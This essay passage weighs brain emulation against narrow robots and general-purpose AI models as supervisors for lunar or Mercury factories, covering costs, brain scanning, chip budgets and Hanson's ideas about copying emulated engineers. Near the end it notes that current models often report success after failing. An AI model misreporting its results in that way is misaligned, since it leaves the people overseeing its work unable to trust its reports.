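Narrow automation still has hard problems, especially making chips away from Earth and running for years without people. But factories on Earth already make every part a digger needs, so engineers have at least one method to start from. Emulation researchers have no such starting point, and they don't yet know which biological details a faithful model needs. Schons warns that predicting a neuron's activity might take hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later discover that they missed something, they have to scan another brain.

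A driverless truck that needs human help twice a day still saves most of a driver's wages, and its owner can spend the savings on a better truck. Schons expects partial emulations to help with research instead, by letting scientists run some experiments on a computer before trying them on living brains, for example in mental health research. That may be a good reason to fund them, but it doesn't replace the workers who repair diggers. An emulation that is 95% complete is also unlikely to be 95% as good as a worker. In 1994 Hanson predicted that brain models that were not quite good enough, perhaps because they handled hormones and emotions wrongly, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

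A mouse emulation might be an exception, since Metzger and colleagues thought robots with a mouse's ability to learn could finish the lunar stage of their plan. But mouse brains evolved to control a mouse's body, and nobody has shown that an emulation of one could learn to operate a digger.

Progress is also easier to measure with narrow machines. If a robot tries to fit a plug a thousand times, engineers can count the failures. Zanichelli and colleagues say brain emulation has no standard tests. They want researchers to check how well a model predicts brain activity, how it behaves in a body, and how it responds to controlled disturbances. Researchers can already do much of this with flies, but in mice and people they will be able to record only a small share of the neurons for the foreseeable future. A finished human emulation would be easier to assess, because someone could talk to it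 and give it an engineering exam. The tests are therefore weakest during the long period between emulating a fly and emulating a person who can talk, when funders would most need to know whether the project was working.

Estimates of the cost of emulation vary widely. Schons guessed tens of billions of dollars, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extrapolated from earlier estimates for smaller brains and got $20–59 trillion just to map a human brain's wiring with electron microscopes. Cheaper microscopes and better software explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested the cheaper methods on a whole mammal's brain.

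A complete set of narrow machines might cost as much as an emulation. Designing one part of Shubov's factory could take 300,000 expert-years, which is within the range he expected and would cost $60 billion at $200,000 per expert-year. But emulated workers would need most of these machines too, and human supervisors can oversee the machines without any emulations.

### One engineer, many copies

The case for uploads depends on what happens after the first successful upload. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book on an economy of emulated people, or "ems", Hanson notes that production needs both machines and workers. Factories can make machines quickly, but extra machines aren't much use without more workers, and human populations grow slowly. If factories could make substitutes for workers as fast as they make machines, he says, the economy might double every month instead of about every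 15 years.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he said Hanson lacks. Hanson's argument about labour is still useful even if the monthly figure is far too high, because a lunar industry that runs short of supervisors has the same problem.

Copying also makes training cheaper. Hanson expects people to spend heavily on training a few emulations and then copy the best ones. He describes an emulated plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. On the Moon, an engineer who had just discovered that ice was jamming a drill could send copies of herself to every site with a stalled drill. Engineers can copy a software fix just as easily, but it works only for the fault they wrote it for. If another drill had stalled for a different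 reason, the engineer's copy at that site could look for the cause.

Uploads would also solve the problem of distance. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that they could travel as data. Sending an emulation of one to three petabytes to Mercury at one gigabit per second would take about three to nine months, and the plant could then copy it on site. The copies could respond to a jammed feed pipe immediately, and Shubov's factory could expand without millions of astronauts leaving Earth.

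But copies of one engineer would also share her blind spots. If she never considers ice, neither will ten thousand copies with the same training. Hanson recognised that a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because its members think alike. He also suggested copying whole teams, which would help if the members had different backgrounds.

### Hands, furnaces and waiting

Hanson says little about how to build good robot bodies. In his talk, he estimates that about 80% of today's jobs are desk jobs, which emulations could do in virtual reality. For physical jobs, emulations would switch between robot bodies, which wouldn't have to look human. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, he expects most emulations to live and work in virtual reality.

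In his 1994 essay, he suggested keeping the brains in one place and having them control bodies remotely. He thought uploads with crude fingers and eyes could soon write novels or do mathematics, and that better bodies might eventually let them do most trades. Until then, he expected janitors' jobs to be safer than programmers'. A lunar plant needs far more digging, carrying and fitting than programming, so early uploads would be least useful for the kind of work it needs most.

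People can already test how much a human mind adds to a robot by steering it remotely. In the T-shirt test, experienced operators who were new to the arm did about as well as the model π0.7. Practice might have helped them, but the result suggests that the arm limited them too. The engineers who tried to save InSight's mole had good judgement, but they had only a small scoop to work with. Uploads on Mars would have had to use the same scoop, though they could have tried their ideas faster.

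Faster minds don't help much with slow physical work either. Hanson's best guess is that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Suppose it takes ten hours of thought and ten hours of test drilling to find out why a drill jams. A thousandfold faster engineer would do the thinking in 36 seconds, but the drilling would still take ten hours. A furnace would also take just as long to heat up. Emulations might eventually invent quicker processes, but they would have to build and test them.

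Hanson's account also doesn't fit well with Armstrong's idea that uploads would take Mercury apart. If the economy doubled every month, money invested on Earth would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The Mercury plan would yield 670-fold growth in five years, or one doubling about every six months, so investors would have little reason to wait for it. Hanson expects less space travel in this period for the same reason. He also thinks the emulation era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, so it could end before the first batch of collectors was ready. If growth were much slower than Hanson expects, the Mercury plan would be more attractive to investors.

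### How many supervisors the chips could run

In the earlier staffing example, a fleet that grew from 1,000 machines to about a billion needed 5.2 million people on shift by the end. If one emulation needs 20,000 current processors, replacing those people with emulations would take 104 billion processors. With 100 million processors, only 5,000 emulations could run, even if the processors were used for nothing else. Those emulations could supervise about a million machines, a size the fleet would reach after ten doublings.

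On these figures, each emulation looks after 200 machines, so the plant needs 100 advanced processors for every digger or furnace. At $40,000 an hour, a 15-minute intervention by an emulation costs $10,000. If each processor uses about a kilowatt, one emulated engineer needs 20 megawatts, ten times the power of NASA's entire 1980 lunar factory. Mercury has plenty of sunlight to supply it, but advanced chips are among the hardest parts for an off-world factory to make. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make their brains and bodies, so a plant that relied on uploads would be limited by its supply of chips rather than people.

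Much better computers could change this. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, it would fall about a thousandfold in twenty years. An emulated engineer would then need the equivalent of 20 processors and cost about $40 an hour. At that rate, 100 million processors could run five million emulated engineers, nearly enough for a billion machines. Schons's date for the first human emulation is also about twenty years away. But a faithful emulation might need ten times as much memory, which would add almost seven years. The low price also depends on memory getting cheaper as quickly as calculation.

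### Scanning a brain takes automation too

Making the first emulation would itself be a large industrial project. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If a laboratory cut it into cubes one millimetre wide, it would have to stain and expand each cube and load it into a microscope. If this handling took an hour and a half per cube, the whole brain would take 1.8 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 900 people. The laboratory would have strong reasons to use robots, and narrow ones would suit the work because they would repeat the same steps indoors on prepared samples.

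The imaging would take thousands of microscopes even with the fastest methods. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), 400 microscopes using one slower method would need about 9,000 years to image a human brain. Schons imagines a "Brain Fab", a facility devoted to emulation with separate areas for imaging, recording brain activity, housing animals and computing.

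Software would also have to do nearly all the work of turning the images into a map. *Catena* (2026) describes a set of programs that each do part of this work, such as tracing neurons, finding synapses or predicting which chemical a neuron releases.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections that human proofreaders had already made. In a test on the male fly's nervous system, they found it could provide 90% of the benefit of one proofreading task at 20% of the cost. The program also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, a job that would have taken a person about four years. This raised the share of connections on the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, so much work remained.

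Emulation therefore depends on the kind of automation that people hope uploads will provide, though the dependence is only partly circular. Staff at a brain laboratory on Earth can call a technician and order spare parts, so the machines there only need to run under supervision. Uploads could then help machines run unattended elsewhere. But engineers who can run tens of thousands of microscopes and the robots that supply them will already have learned a lot about managing large fleets of narrow machines.

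### General-purpose models as another source of judgement

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine would be so hard that people might learn to copy brains first. In a later talk, he said experienced AI researchers usually told him their field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. That estimate now looks much too long. General-purpose models already do a good deal of an engineer's desk work, while nobody has emulated even a worm.

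These models also need far fewer chips. If one copy runs on 16 processors, the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could run 1,250 copies. A hundred million processors could run 6.25 million copies, more than the 5.2 million supervisors needed for a billion machines. This comparison only holds if a copy can do a supervisor's job. Current models often report success after failing, and nobody has shown that one can keep a mine or factory running for months without human help.

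Human engineers can do this work, but a generic first emulation would have to train as an engineer before anyone could compare it with a general model.

General models can also already be tried in real plants. Emulations would be most valuable if these models remained poor at diagnosing unfamiliar faults until the late 2040s while robot hands and computer memory kept improving. Hanson thought ordinary software might eventually take over the emulations' jobs one task at a time. If such software learns to diagnose faults before anyone emulates a person, a lunar plant may never need emulated engineers.
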